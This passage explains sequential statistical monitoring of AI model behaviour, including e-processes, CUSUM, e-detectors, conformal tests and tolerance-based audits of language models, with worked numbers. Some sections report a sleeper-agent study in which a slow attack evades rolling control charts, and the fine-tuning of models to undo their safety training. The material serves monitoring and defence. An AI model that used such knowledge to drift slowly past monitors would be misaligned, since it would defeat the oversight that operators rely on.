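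A fixed bet works less well when the change is smaller than the one it was designed for. If the true rate is 6%, the bet designed for 7% barely grows and takes about 16,500 replies, more than a month. The bet designed for 6% would take about 3,100. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, found a similar sensitivity in simulated trials with 200 patients per group and response rates of 45% and 30%. Power was 72% with the best bet size, 0.31, but only 12% with a size of 0.10. False positives stayed below the 2.5% limit throughout, so a poor bet reduces power but does not make the test invalid.

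An operator who does not know how large the rise might be can use past replies to choose the bet. In the *plug-in* method, the operator estimates the current rate before each reply and bets as if the estimate were true. The estimate needs smoothing, such as adding 100 imaginary replies with six flagged, because one based on too few replies can lead to a ruinous bet. When the estimate is below 5%, the operator bets nothing. The proof still applies because λ can depend on the past in any way.

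The *mixture* method protects the operator against a poor guess of the true rate by dividing the initial money among several bets and adding up the results. If a third goes on each of 6%, 7% and 10%, the bet that suits the true rate must grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold to raise the alarm by itself. At a true rate of 7%, the alarm then takes at most about 290 more replies on average.

The operator must not run many betting strategies and report only the one that made the most money, which Ramdas and colleagues call e-hacking. The guarantee holds however often the operator checks the results, as long as each bet is placed before its outcome is known.

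### Graded scores and unknown baselines

Many judges give a grade between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Such grades may pile up at a few values or follow no standard distribution, so a likelihood ratio would require a model that nobody has. The bet needs no model. To test whether the average grade is at most μ, the operator multiplies by

1 + λ(Z − μ), with λ between 0 and 1/μ

where Z is the next grade. The expected multiplier depends only on the average of Z, so the bet is fair or unfavourable under every distribution whose average is at most μ. With μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a grade of 0.8 multiplies the money by 1.3 and a grade of 0 multiplies it by 0.9. The test can detect only a change in the average. If mild failures become both harmless and severe ones in equal measure, the money will not grow.

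A similar bet works without knowing the old rate. In a paired comparison of two versions, let D be the new score on a prompt minus the old one, which is −1, 0 or 1. If the two versions have the same rate, D averages zero whatever that rate is, so 1 + λD is a fair bet. Sokolova and Sokolov use this construction to compare pairs of patients. When failures are independent at 5% and 7%, the best bet takes about 1,700 prompts on average to detect the difference. When the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on another 2% of prompts, every nonzero difference is +1. With λ = 0.9, five of these are enough, because 1.9⁵ is about 25, and they take about 250 prompts to appear.

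### Confidence sequences

To estimate how far the rate has moved, which an alarm does not show, the operator can run a separate betting game against every possible rate, starting each with 1 unit and discarding a rate once the money in its game reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the money in the game against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The remaining rates therefore form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed to have that coverage only at a single sample size chosen beforehand.

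Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After t scores the interval is

average ± σ √[ (tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln((tρ² + 1)/α²) ]

where α is the error rate and ρ is a constant that the operator chooses in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular sample size. For large samples, an estimated standard deviation can replace σ at the cost of an exact guarantee.

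Allowing unlimited looks requires a wider interval. With α = 5%, it is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval at the sample size for which ρ is tuned, 1.65 times as wide at ten times that size and nearly twice as wide at a tenth of it. After 1,030 replies, the operator would report a rate of 5% as accurate to within 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.3. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many replies. Other constructions can reduce the gap in the long run but cannot eliminate it, because the ordinary interval is certain to miss the true value eventually.

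In return, the interval remains valid at the moment of an alarm, when ordinary estimates are exaggerated. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a set of course notes, simulates trials with up to ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53, because they tended to stop when chance had made the effect look large.

### Planning the looks in advance

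A test that allows checks at any time also needs more replies to detect the same rise. A fixed test for a rise from 5% to 7% has 80% power at about 820 replies. By then the money has reached 20 in about 64% of runs, and it takes about 1,200 replies to reach 20 in 80% of runs. An operator who knows in advance when the results will be checked can recover much of this loss.

*Group-sequential designs* fix a maximum number of observations and a schedule of looks at the data, and use a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, as in the table above. With five looks and 90% power, its maximum sample size is 21% larger than that of a fixed-size trial, but its average sample size is 31% smaller when the treatments differ. Going from five looks to twenty reduces the average by only another 3%.

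With a constant significance level, a final p-value below 0.05 may still not count as significant. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock analysed as if it had been planned with five looks, the final p-value was below 0.05 but above the required 0.0158. The O'Brien–Fleming design avoids most such cases by making early stopping very hard. Its levels for five looks are 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417, so the last test is close to an ordinary test at 0.05. A later refinement, *alpha spending*, specifies how much of the permitted error may have been used by each stage, so the exact dates of the looks can vary.

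Sokolova and Sokolov compared the methods in simulated trials with 20 looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. An O'Brien–Fleming-type design had 86.1% power and the e-process had 72.3%, while repeated ordinary tests gave 14.8% false positives. With five looks the gap widened to 87.0% against 68.6%. They also report that the e-process has more power when the analyst looks after every pair of patients, but this is doubtful because the group-sequential boundary in that comparison had an error rate of 4.3% and so was not properly calibrated.

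The group-sequential design is the better choice for a review of an update that will end after a fixed period, such as ten evenings, but its guarantee ends with the schedule. If the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive on the tenth evening, an e-process lets the operator keep collecting replies and testing them, whereas the group-sequential design has already used up its permitted error.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

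Many Bayesian statisticians think the problem of repeated looks comes from using p-values. In Bayesian inference, the odds that the rate has risen equal the prior odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which for two specific rates is the same likelihood ratio as the operator's money. The decision to stop depends only on the replies already seen, so given those replies it has the same probability under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio. A ratio of 20 therefore means the same thing whether the operator planned to stop there or looked a thousand times.

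The opposing tradition judges a procedure by how often it leads to wrong conclusions. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, describes how Peter Armitage, whose work brought sequential methods into medicine, made it a primary requirement to control the probabilities of both false positives and false negatives. By this standard, a threshold on the Bayesian probability is no safer than one on a p-value. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials, stopping as soon as the probability of benefit exceeded 97.5% produced a false positive rate of 13.5% over 20 looks. Reducing that rate to the intended 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%.

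A Bayesian can answer that this simulation made the two treatments exactly equal, a case to which the prior gave a probability of zero. Both sides can be right because they measure different things, as the example of the assistant shows. Suppose one update in ten raises the rate from 5% to 7%. Among 1,000 updates, all 100 harmful ones eventually trigger an alarm by bringing the money to 20, and so do about 40 of the 900 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate among harmless updates is 4.5%, within the 5% limit set by Ville's inequality. Of the 140 alarms, 100 are correct, or 71%, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the ratio at which the monitor typically stops.

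Unlike the 4.5%, the 71% depends on how common harmful updates are. The Bayesian threshold does too. Polson and colleagues set it at the prior odds against a change, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a missed change. If those odds are nine to one and a missed change causes three times the loss of a false alarm, the operator should act when the ratio reaches 3. At that threshold, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the probability of a false alarm is at most one in three.

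The money and the Bayes factor no longer agree when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, such as two versions with the same unknown rate. The Bayes factor then averages over those possibilities, and Ramdas and Wang explain that its error guarantee holds on average over the prior but usually not for each rate. An operator with a long record of past updates can estimate a prior and has good reason to use it. An operator without such a record can use the e-process, whose guarantee does not depend on guessing a prior.

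### Monitoring language models with e-processes

Methods for language models use these tests at different scales. *CELEUS* (2026) applies them to evaluations in which correct labels are expensive. It combines cheap substitute scores with correct labels for selected items, and its intervals remain valid as the labels come in. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that monitors a model as it works through a single task. A verifier scores the work after each step, and the method divides the probability of those scores among failed attempts by their probability among successful ones. The null hypothesis is that the attempt will succeed, so a false alarm flags an attempt that would have succeeded. The method must estimate both probabilities from earlier attempts, which weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability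 over that earlier sample.

Checking many scores is a separate problem from checking many times. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes this distinction for physicists, who search over many possible signals as well as over time. An operator who runs 20 e-processes, one for each kind of misbehaviour, with a threshold of 20 each, could get a false alarm on more than half of all unchanged systems. Raising each threshold to 400 restores the 5% limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, but roughly doubles the average time to detect a change.

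The e-process also works best when the operator knows when to start it. The money shrinks while the system is unchanged, and after 60 days at exactly 5% it would typically be about e⁻¹⁰². If the rate then rose to 7%, the bet would take about 56 days to recover the loss and reach 20, whereas a bet started on the day of the change would take less than two. A monitor must therefore keep starting new bets when the time of the change is unknown.

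## How is a change at an unknown time detected?

A bet that loses money before a change must win it back afterwards, so the delay in detecting the change grows with the time already run. For the assistant, the delay was 56 days when the change came after 60 days, and it would be about 330 days if the change came after a year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that tests which assume nothing about the distribution can also have delays proportional to the time already run. Dividing the money among bets on several possible new rates does not solve this problem, because the bets still lose money before the change.

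A monitor can avoid such delays by giving weight mainly to recent scores, or by testing every possible starting date for the change.

### Charts of recent scores

Walter Shewhart's control chart compares each new measurement Xₜ with fixed limits around the baseline average μ, usually three standard deviations away:

alarm if |Xₜ − μ| > 3σ

The measurement can be one day's count or an average over the last few days. For the assistant, the upper limit is 25 + 3 × 4.87, or 39.6, so the earlier rule of raising an alarm at 40 flagged replies was a Shewhart chart. The chart uses only the current measurement, so it works best for large, sudden changes. A jump to 10% nearly always triggers an alarm on the first day. A jump to 7% takes an average of 4.8 days to trigger one, and a jump to 6% takes 24.

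An *exponentially weighted moving average* keeps some memory of earlier days:

Mₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Mₜ₋₁, with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16, and earlier counts progressively less. The long-run standard deviation of Mₜ is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which here is a third of the daily count's standard deviation, so the three-standard-deviation limit drops from 39.6 to 29.9. After a jump to 7%, the expected value of the moving average reaches that limit on the third day. The method suits small or moderate changes that last, and a smaller λ suits smaller changes.

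### Testing every possible starting date

E. S. Page published the *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, in 1954. Let Lₜ be the likelihood ratio of the new rate to the old one for the observation at time t. If the change began at time k, the evidence for it is the sum of ln L from k to now. Page's statistic is the largest of these sums over all possible k. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, attribute its popularity to a shortcut that makes it unnecessary to store past data:

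Tₜ = max(0, Tₜ₋₁ + ln Lₜ)

The total resets to zero whenever the evidence since the last restart favours the old rate. A year without a change therefore doesn't build up a negative total that later evidence of a change would have to offset.

A day with c flagged replies out of 500 has ln L = 0.358 × (c − 29.74). Dividing everything by 0.358 makes the calculation easy to do by hand. Each day, the analyst adds the count minus 29.74 to the total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The constant 29.74 lies between the average daily counts before and after the change, 25 and 35, so the total tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

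The *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all the possible starting dates instead of picking the largest:

Rₜ = Lₜ × (1 + Rₜ₋₁)

It suits much the same changes as CUSUM, but it also counts evidence spread over several neighbouring dates. The table shows the methods applied to the ordinary week from the start of the report and three days at 7%. The change comes at the start of day 61. The moving average starts at 25 and the other two statistics start at zero.

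| Day | Flagged replies | Moving average | CUSUM total | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 22 | 24.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 55 | 31 | 25.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 56 | 25 | 25.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 57 | 18 | 24.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 58 | 28 | 24.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 59 | 24 | 24.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 33 | 26.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 61 | 36 | 28.3 | 9.5 | 46 |
| 62 | 29 | 28.4 | 8.8 | 36 |
| 63 | 34 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 169 |
| Alarm limit | 40 | 29.9 | 12 | 120 |

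CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both raise the alarm on day 63, although no single day comes near the Shewhart limit of 40. The moving average falls just short of its limit, which is somewhat stricter than the other three. Those three each allow about one false alarm a year.

On average, this CUSUM takes about 2.9 days to detect a rise to 7%, compared with 4.8 for the Shewhart chart. For a rise to 6%, it takes about 10 days, compared with 24. For a jump to 10%, both the CUSUM and the simpler Shewhart chart take only about a day.

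### Dating the change

After an alarm, the operator will want to know when the change began, to find out what else happened then. The natural estimate is the starting date with the largest sum, which in a CUSUM record is the day after the total was last zero. In this example the estimate is day 60, one day too early, because the count that day happened to be high.

The Shiryaev–Roberts sum shows how uncertain the estimated start date is. On day 63 the sum is 169, of which a start on day 60 contributes 106, day 61 contributes 33, day 59 contributes 14 and day 58 contributes 7. If every date was equally likely beforehand and the new rate is 7%, each date's share of the sum is the probability that the change started then, which is 63% for day 60, 20% for day 61, 8% for day 59 and 4% for day 58. An operator who looked only for events on day 60 would miss the true cause.

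A start on day 60 and a start on day 61 imply the same rate on every day except day 60, so later data cannot change the ratio between them, which stays at 3.2. Timestamps within the day can narrow the date a little. For gradual drift, the estimate marks roughly when the scores began to fit the new rate better than the old one, which may be months after the drift started.

### Run length, delay and the best possible method

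A monitor that runs indefinitely needs a different measure of false alarms from the 5% rate used for a single test. That measure is the *average run length*, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when the system has not changed. In the example, an observation is one day's batch of 500 replies.

The expected *detection delay*, from a change to the alarm it causes, depends on when the change happens, so theorists usually compare methods by the worst case. One definition takes the largest value, over all possible change times v, of

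E[τ − v + 1 | τ ≥ v]

where τ is the time of the alarm and v is the first observation after the change. Gary Lorden's stricter definition also assumes the least favourable scores before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes while the total is zero, since any higher total brings the alarm forward. The lucky count on day 60 gave the total in the table a head start of 3.3.

Lorden proved in 1971 that no method with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay much below

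ln γ / D

when γ is large, and that CUSUM attains this limit. Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln L per observation after the change. For the assistant D is 1.88 a day, so a run length of 365 days gives a delay of about 3.1 days, close to the 2.9 above. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay, by Lorden's definition, for its average run length. The Shewhart chart does not attain the limit, because it never compares possible starting dates.

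Both theorems assume independent observations and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. An operator rarely knows the new rate in advance. The *generalised likelihood ratio* method searches over all possible new rates and starting dates, but it generally has to store and rescan past observations. Adaptive versions of CUSUM estimate the new rate as observations arrive. Wang and Xie trace the idea to a method from 2000 that made the estimate with an exponentially weighted moving average.

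A long average run length does not by itself rule out early false alarms. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out, a method could raise an alarm almost immediately on many unchanged systems and still have a long average because it runs for a very long time on the rest. A method with a finite average run length is also certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so it cannot limit the probability of ever raising one to 5%.

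### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts to cases where the likelihood ratio cannot be written down. The method starts a new e-process at every observation and adds the e-processes together. In betting terms, the operator receives one unit of money at each observation and bets it from then on against the claim that nothing has changed.

The false-alarm guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Let Mₙ be the operator's total after n days, when the operator has received n units. None of the bets has an expected profit while the system is unchanged, so for any rule for stopping at a time τ,

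E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

An *e-detector* is a non-negative process whose expected value, if no change has occurred, is at most the expected number of days until the operator stops, whatever stopping rule the operator uses. If the operator stops when its value reaches A, the expected value at that point is at least A, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least A days. If the operator also stops after m days at the latest, the expected stopping time is at most m days, so the chance of a false alarm within m days is at most m/A. With A = 365, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most about 8%.

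This needs no simulation, and as with a single bet, the replies don't have to be independent as long as the chance of a flagged reply never exceeds 5% before the change. For graded scores, the operator can use the bets on an average from the previous section, whatever the distribution of the grades. Other e-processes test whether two streams have the same distribution, so an e-detector built from them could signal when two versions of a model begin to differ.

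Shin and colleagues use a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, as their example. They assumed that before any improvement, the team's chance of winning each game, given its earlier results, was at most 49% but could vary from game to game. With a threshold of 1,000, the average run length was at least 1,000 games, or more than 12 regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. When they used point differences instead of wins, the version that adds up the bets raised the alarm in March 2015, and the version that takes the largest bet raised it in February 2016.

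That gap arises because the largest bet can never exceed the sum, so the same threshold is stricter than necessary for a CUSUM-type detector. To guarantee a run length of 365 days for the assistant, the operator would have to raise the CUSUM limit from 12 to 16.5. The actual average run length would then be about five years, and the average delay at 7% would grow from 2.9 days to 3.8. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator cannot calculate an exact threshold.

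Not knowing the new distribution can add only a small delay. In one set of simulations, a success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the target run length was 500 observations. The best possible CUSUM, which was given both rates, had a worst average delay of 91 observations, compared with 124 for the generalised likelihood ratio method. The summed e-detector, which was given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new rate, was often faster than the CUSUM when the change came late. This is consistent with Moustakides's theorem, which applies only to the worst time for a change.

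An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can divide one unit of money among all future days, in ever smaller shares, instead of receiving a new unit each day. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time monitored before the change. With shares proportional to k^−1.1 on day k and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, a change after a year would take about a week to detect, compared with 330 days for the single old bet.

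### Testing whether the order matters

The methods so far need a reference, such as a baseline rate of 5%, but *conformal test martingales* do not. They test whether the observations are exchangeable. A change breaks exchangeability because later observations then differ from earlier ones.

The analyst first chooses a measure of how strange an observation looks among all those seen so far, such as a day's count for the assistant. The p-value of the newest observation is the share of observations to date, including itself, that look stranger, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The analyst bets against exchangeability by multiplying the money by f(p), where f is any non-negative function that averages 1 over that interval. With f(p) = 0.15p^−0.85, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by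 7.5 and a p-value of 0.5 by 0.27.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) applied such a bet to 9,298 handwritten digits. A digit counted as strange if its nearest neighbour with the same label was far away compared with the nearest one with a different label. In the original order, the money grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸. After Vovk shuffled the same digits, it ended at 0.0142, so the order alone produced the difference. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses these bets to decide when a prediction model needs new training.

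In the shuffled run, the bet also loses money while nothing changes, which is a familiar problem. Vovk addresses this by applying the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules to the bet, which guarantees an average run length of at least the threshold. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that these versions can still be slow, because they reuse one betting scheme that may suit the new distribution badly. Their method restarts a mixture of bets at every date and learns how to score strangeness. Its detection delay approaches the best possible rate as the run length grows. In a simulation with a simpler fixed score, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

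The test adds each new observation to its comparison set, so a change it misses early may never trigger an alarm. For example, after 60 days at 5% and 600 at 7%, a count of 35 looks ordinary. The test also reacts to any effect of order, including correlation between neighbouring days, even when the system has not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions whether exchangeability holds when the monitored model keeps learning and produces the scores itself.

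According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the guarantee also holds only if the operator decides when to stop from the p-values alone. It covers an operator who waits for the money to reach a fixed threshold, but not one who reads the replies and picks a striking moment to report the money.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A *frozen baseline* is set from an initial period, such as the assistant's first 60 days, and then stays fixed. A *rolling baseline* is updated to cover the most recent stretch of the record. The choice between them matters most when change is gradual.

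Suppose the assistant's rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. A rolling 60-day baseline lags about a month behind, so the expected daily count is only half a reply above the baseline average, while the daily standard deviation is about 5. No chart using that baseline would reliably detect the rise, even after 20 months, when the rate has reached 7%. The CUSUM with a frozen baseline would very probably raise an alarm within six months, but it would also raise one if users had merely moved from factual look-ups to harder tasks.

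*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem in simulated groups of five AI agents. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with its own memory of questions and answers, and the agents learned by questioning one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so a healthy group had to keep changing too. The researchers reduced the group's answers at each step to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. Natural learning caused repeated false alarms when the control limits were frozen after step 300, but the number stayed largely within limits based on the last 200 steps.

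They then added a sleeper agent, which behaved normally until step 400 and then gave a planted phrase in up to 75% of its answers. When the agent reached that level within 10 steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms. When the agent took 800 steps, the chart's limits drifted along with the group and it largely missed the attack, even though the other agents' accuracy suffered for longer than in the fast attack. In 100 repeated runs, which used a simple rule instead of the language model to save cost, the strictest chart hardly distinguished the slow attack from no attack.

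Helm and colleagues also prove why this happens. If the average shifts once and nothing else changes, a chart with a window of w steps has extra power only during the first w steps. After that, both the new scores and the baseline come from the shifted distribution, and the alarm rate returns to its ordinary level. Using a CUSUM to accumulate evidence does not solve the problem if it measures deviations from a rolling baseline, because it stops gaining evidence once the window has moved past the shift.

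Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 sleepers planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate. With a smaller pool of questions, a single sleeper reached every agent, but in networks of 1,000 or more agents the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%. In the main experiments, the researchers calculated the one-number summary from the whole run, including later steps, which gave the charts an advantage over a live monitor.

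Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. They have not proved this for monitors in general, but a method that sees only the scores cannot distinguish learning from sabotage when both move the scores in the same way. An operator can run the rolling chart to detect sudden changes and the frozen chart to track the total change since the baseline period. Resetting the frozen baseline only after someone has examined the cause of an alarm keeps slow drift from being absorbed into it automatically.

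## How should sensitivity and false-alarm limits be set?

The company has to decide the smallest change worth acting on, because no formula can determine it. A rise from 5% to 7% gives the assistant's users ten more false claims a day, and a rise to 5.4% gives them two. If the company would withdraw an update over ten extra false claims but not over two, it needs a monitor that detects a rise to 7% quickly, but the monitor can be slow to detect a rise to 5.4%.

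Financial firms often instead use a fixed threshold on the *Population Stability Index*, which compares the shares of scores in each range between two periods. If the shares are qᵢ in the baseline and pᵢ now, the index is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and firms usually treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such thresholds have no known error rates. They can also be very insensitive. The assistant's rise to 7% gives an index of only 0.007, and the index would not pass 0.2 until the rate reached about 19%.

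A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. Each one takes up an investigator's time, and Solozobov warns that false alarms also erode trust and can lead to needless retraining. A late alarm lets harm accumulate, and a slow monitor can miss a change entirely, for example if the company replaces the assistant every two weeks but the monitor needs three weeks to detect the change.

### How delay depends on the size of the change

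Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a simple guarantee for a CUSUM chart with an alarm limit of b: the average run length is at least e^b. An operator who wants a run length of γ replies can therefore set b = ln γ. After the change, each reply adds an average of D to the total, so the total reaches the limit after roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D

This matches Lorden's lower bound from the previous section, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. For scores of 0 and 1, with an old rate p₀ and a new rate p₁,

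D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For small changes it is close to (p₁ − p₀)²/[2p₀(1 − p₀)], so halving the change roughly quadruples the delay.

One false alarm a year means γ = 182,500 replies, and ln γ = 12.1. For a rise to 7%, D is 0.0038 and the delay is about 3,200 replies, or six days. For a rise to 6%, D is 0.00099 and the delay is about 12,200 replies, or 24 days. The table gives the delay in days for other choices.

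| New rate | One false alarm a month | One a year | One in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 7% | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 6% | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| 5.5% | 75 | 95 | 113 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10/D to the delay, which is just over a day at 7%. Designing for 6% instead of 7% adds 18 days. An operator who wants faster alarms therefore gains little by accepting more false ones. Scoring more replies a day, or not trying to detect the smallest changes, shortens the delay much more.

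The delays in the table are longer than necessary. With the limit at ln 182,500, a CUSUM updated after every reply would actually raise a false alarm only about once in 300 years, because the guarantee is loose when each reply provides so little evidence. Tuning the limit to give one false alarm a year shortens the delay to about 2.9 days at 7%, as in the previous section, and 8.4 days at 6%. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about the same delay under either limit.

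### Weighing false alarms against delay

The delay formula also shows how rare false alarms should be. Suppose a false alarm costs F, each day of undetected change costs c, and harmful changes arrive at an average rate of ν a day. With γ in days and D per day, the average daily cost is roughly

F/γ + νc ln γ / D

which is smallest at γ = FD/(νc). If a false alarm costs as much as one more day at 7% and such rises happen twice a year, the best run length is 1.88 × 365/2, or about 340 days. If a false alarm costs ten times as much, the run length should be ten times as long, and each real change then goes undetected for about 1.2 more days.

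In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev found the rule that minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay in detecting a change, as Halme and Koivunen describe. If a change is equally likely to begin at each observation, the rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that it has already begun reaches a threshold. A threshold of 95% keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, provided the assumed frequency of changes is right.

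Both calculations assume that every day of delay does the same harm. The harm may instead compound, as when later work builds on a coding agent's mistakes. Vincent Poor studied a penalty that grows by a constant factor with each observation. For this penalty, the best monitor is a CUSUM that adds a small constant at every step, as if each observation brought a little extra evidence of a change.

### A tolerance for small changes

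A monitor that tests for any departure from 5% will in time raise alarms about changes too small to matter. To avoid this, the operator can set a *tolerance*, the largest change that should not raise an alarm. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the operator bets against a rate of 6% instead of 5%, and an assistant at 5.8% counts as unchanged. The tolerance also slows detection of larger changes. For a rise to 7%, the delay formula compares 7% with 6% instead of 5%, and the delay grows from six days to 29.

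Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance into a betting test that compares two versions of a language model. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives the old version's reply a score s and the new version's reply a score s′, each between 0 and 1. The test then multiplies the money by

[1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)] / e^ε

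where ε is the tolerance and φ is a small neural network whose output always lies between −½ and ½. The test trains the network on earlier scores to make the money grow as fast as possible.

The *neural net distance* between the two versions is the largest expected value of φ(s) − φ(s′) over all permitted networks. If this distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The money is therefore an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5%. For scores of 0 and 1, the distance is no larger than the difference between the two rates. For graded scores, it can also reflect changes in the shape of the distribution, such as mild failures being replaced by a mixture of harmless and severe ones.

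The first experiments used no tolerance. Richter and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by training them further on unsafe answers, and saved ten stages of each. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the toxicity of the models' replies. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the stages closest to the original Llama 3, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. When each original model was compared with itself, fewer than 5% of runs gave a false alarm. With 24 runs, that means at most one false alarm, so the mathematical proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment.

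They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and turning code into text, and its average toxicity rose. The smallest tolerance they tried, 0.0038, was the distance between the original Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five new versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. Detection fell as the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 runs gave an alarm at two settings where the tolerance exceeded that distance. A test with a true error rate of 5% would give three or more such alarms about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a fault.

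The last experiment used translation from English into French and Spanish. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 prompted with and without worked examples. They then compared Llama 3 without worked examples to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Llama 3 averaged 0.17 for overlap with reference translations and Aya averaged 0.30. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

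These were large changes. For small changes in a noisy 0-or-1 score, dividing by e^ε is an inefficient way to build in a tolerance, because it reduces the money by the full tolerance on every prompt, however small the bet. Suppose the old version fails on 5% of prompts and the new one on 7%, independently, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Without a tolerance, the money would grow by at most 0.18% per prompt. The division removes about 1% per prompt, so the money shrinks, and the test will probably never detect this change, even though it is twice the tolerance. The proof that the test eventually detects every change larger than the tolerance assumes that the bets earn more than the division removes, which is not true here.

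The operator can avoid this by subtracting the tolerance, ε, inside the bet. If D is the new score minus the old and λ is the size of the bet, the multiplier 1 + λ(D − ε) is fair or unfavourable whenever the rate has risen by at most ε. The tolerance then lowers the multiplier by only λε, which is small when the bet is small. In the same example, the best bet of this kind raises the alarm after about 6,700 prompts.

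The neural net distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the retrained stages of Llama 3, Richter and colleagues found that the estimate kept rising as they added data, until they had used the entire dataset. An operator who takes the tolerance from a reference change should therefore estimate it with about as much data as the test will use.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Aya raised the alarm by translating better than Llama 3, since the neural net distance does not distinguish improvement from decline. Tests for harmful shifts do. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm as an increase in the model's *risk*, which is its average loss on some measure such as the share of wrong answers. The null hypothesis is that

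risk in use ≤ risk on the baseline data + tolerance

The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk and a confidence sequence that gives a lower bound on the risk while the system is in use. The alarm is raised when the lower bound on the risk in use exceeds the upper bound on the baseline risk by more than the tolerance. If each bound fails with probability 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever form the shift takes.

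Uncertainty about the baseline acts as an extra tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance of the scores, adds 0.8 percentage points to the assistant's threshold with 30,000 baseline replies. A bound that accounts for the low variance of a 5% rate adds about 0.4 points.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on several kinds of distorted image, allowing its error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points. Only shifting the digit's position consistently did harm, although to a human eye this was arguably the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently pushed performance past the tolerance. A test for any change in the images would not distinguish the harmful changes from the tolerable ones.

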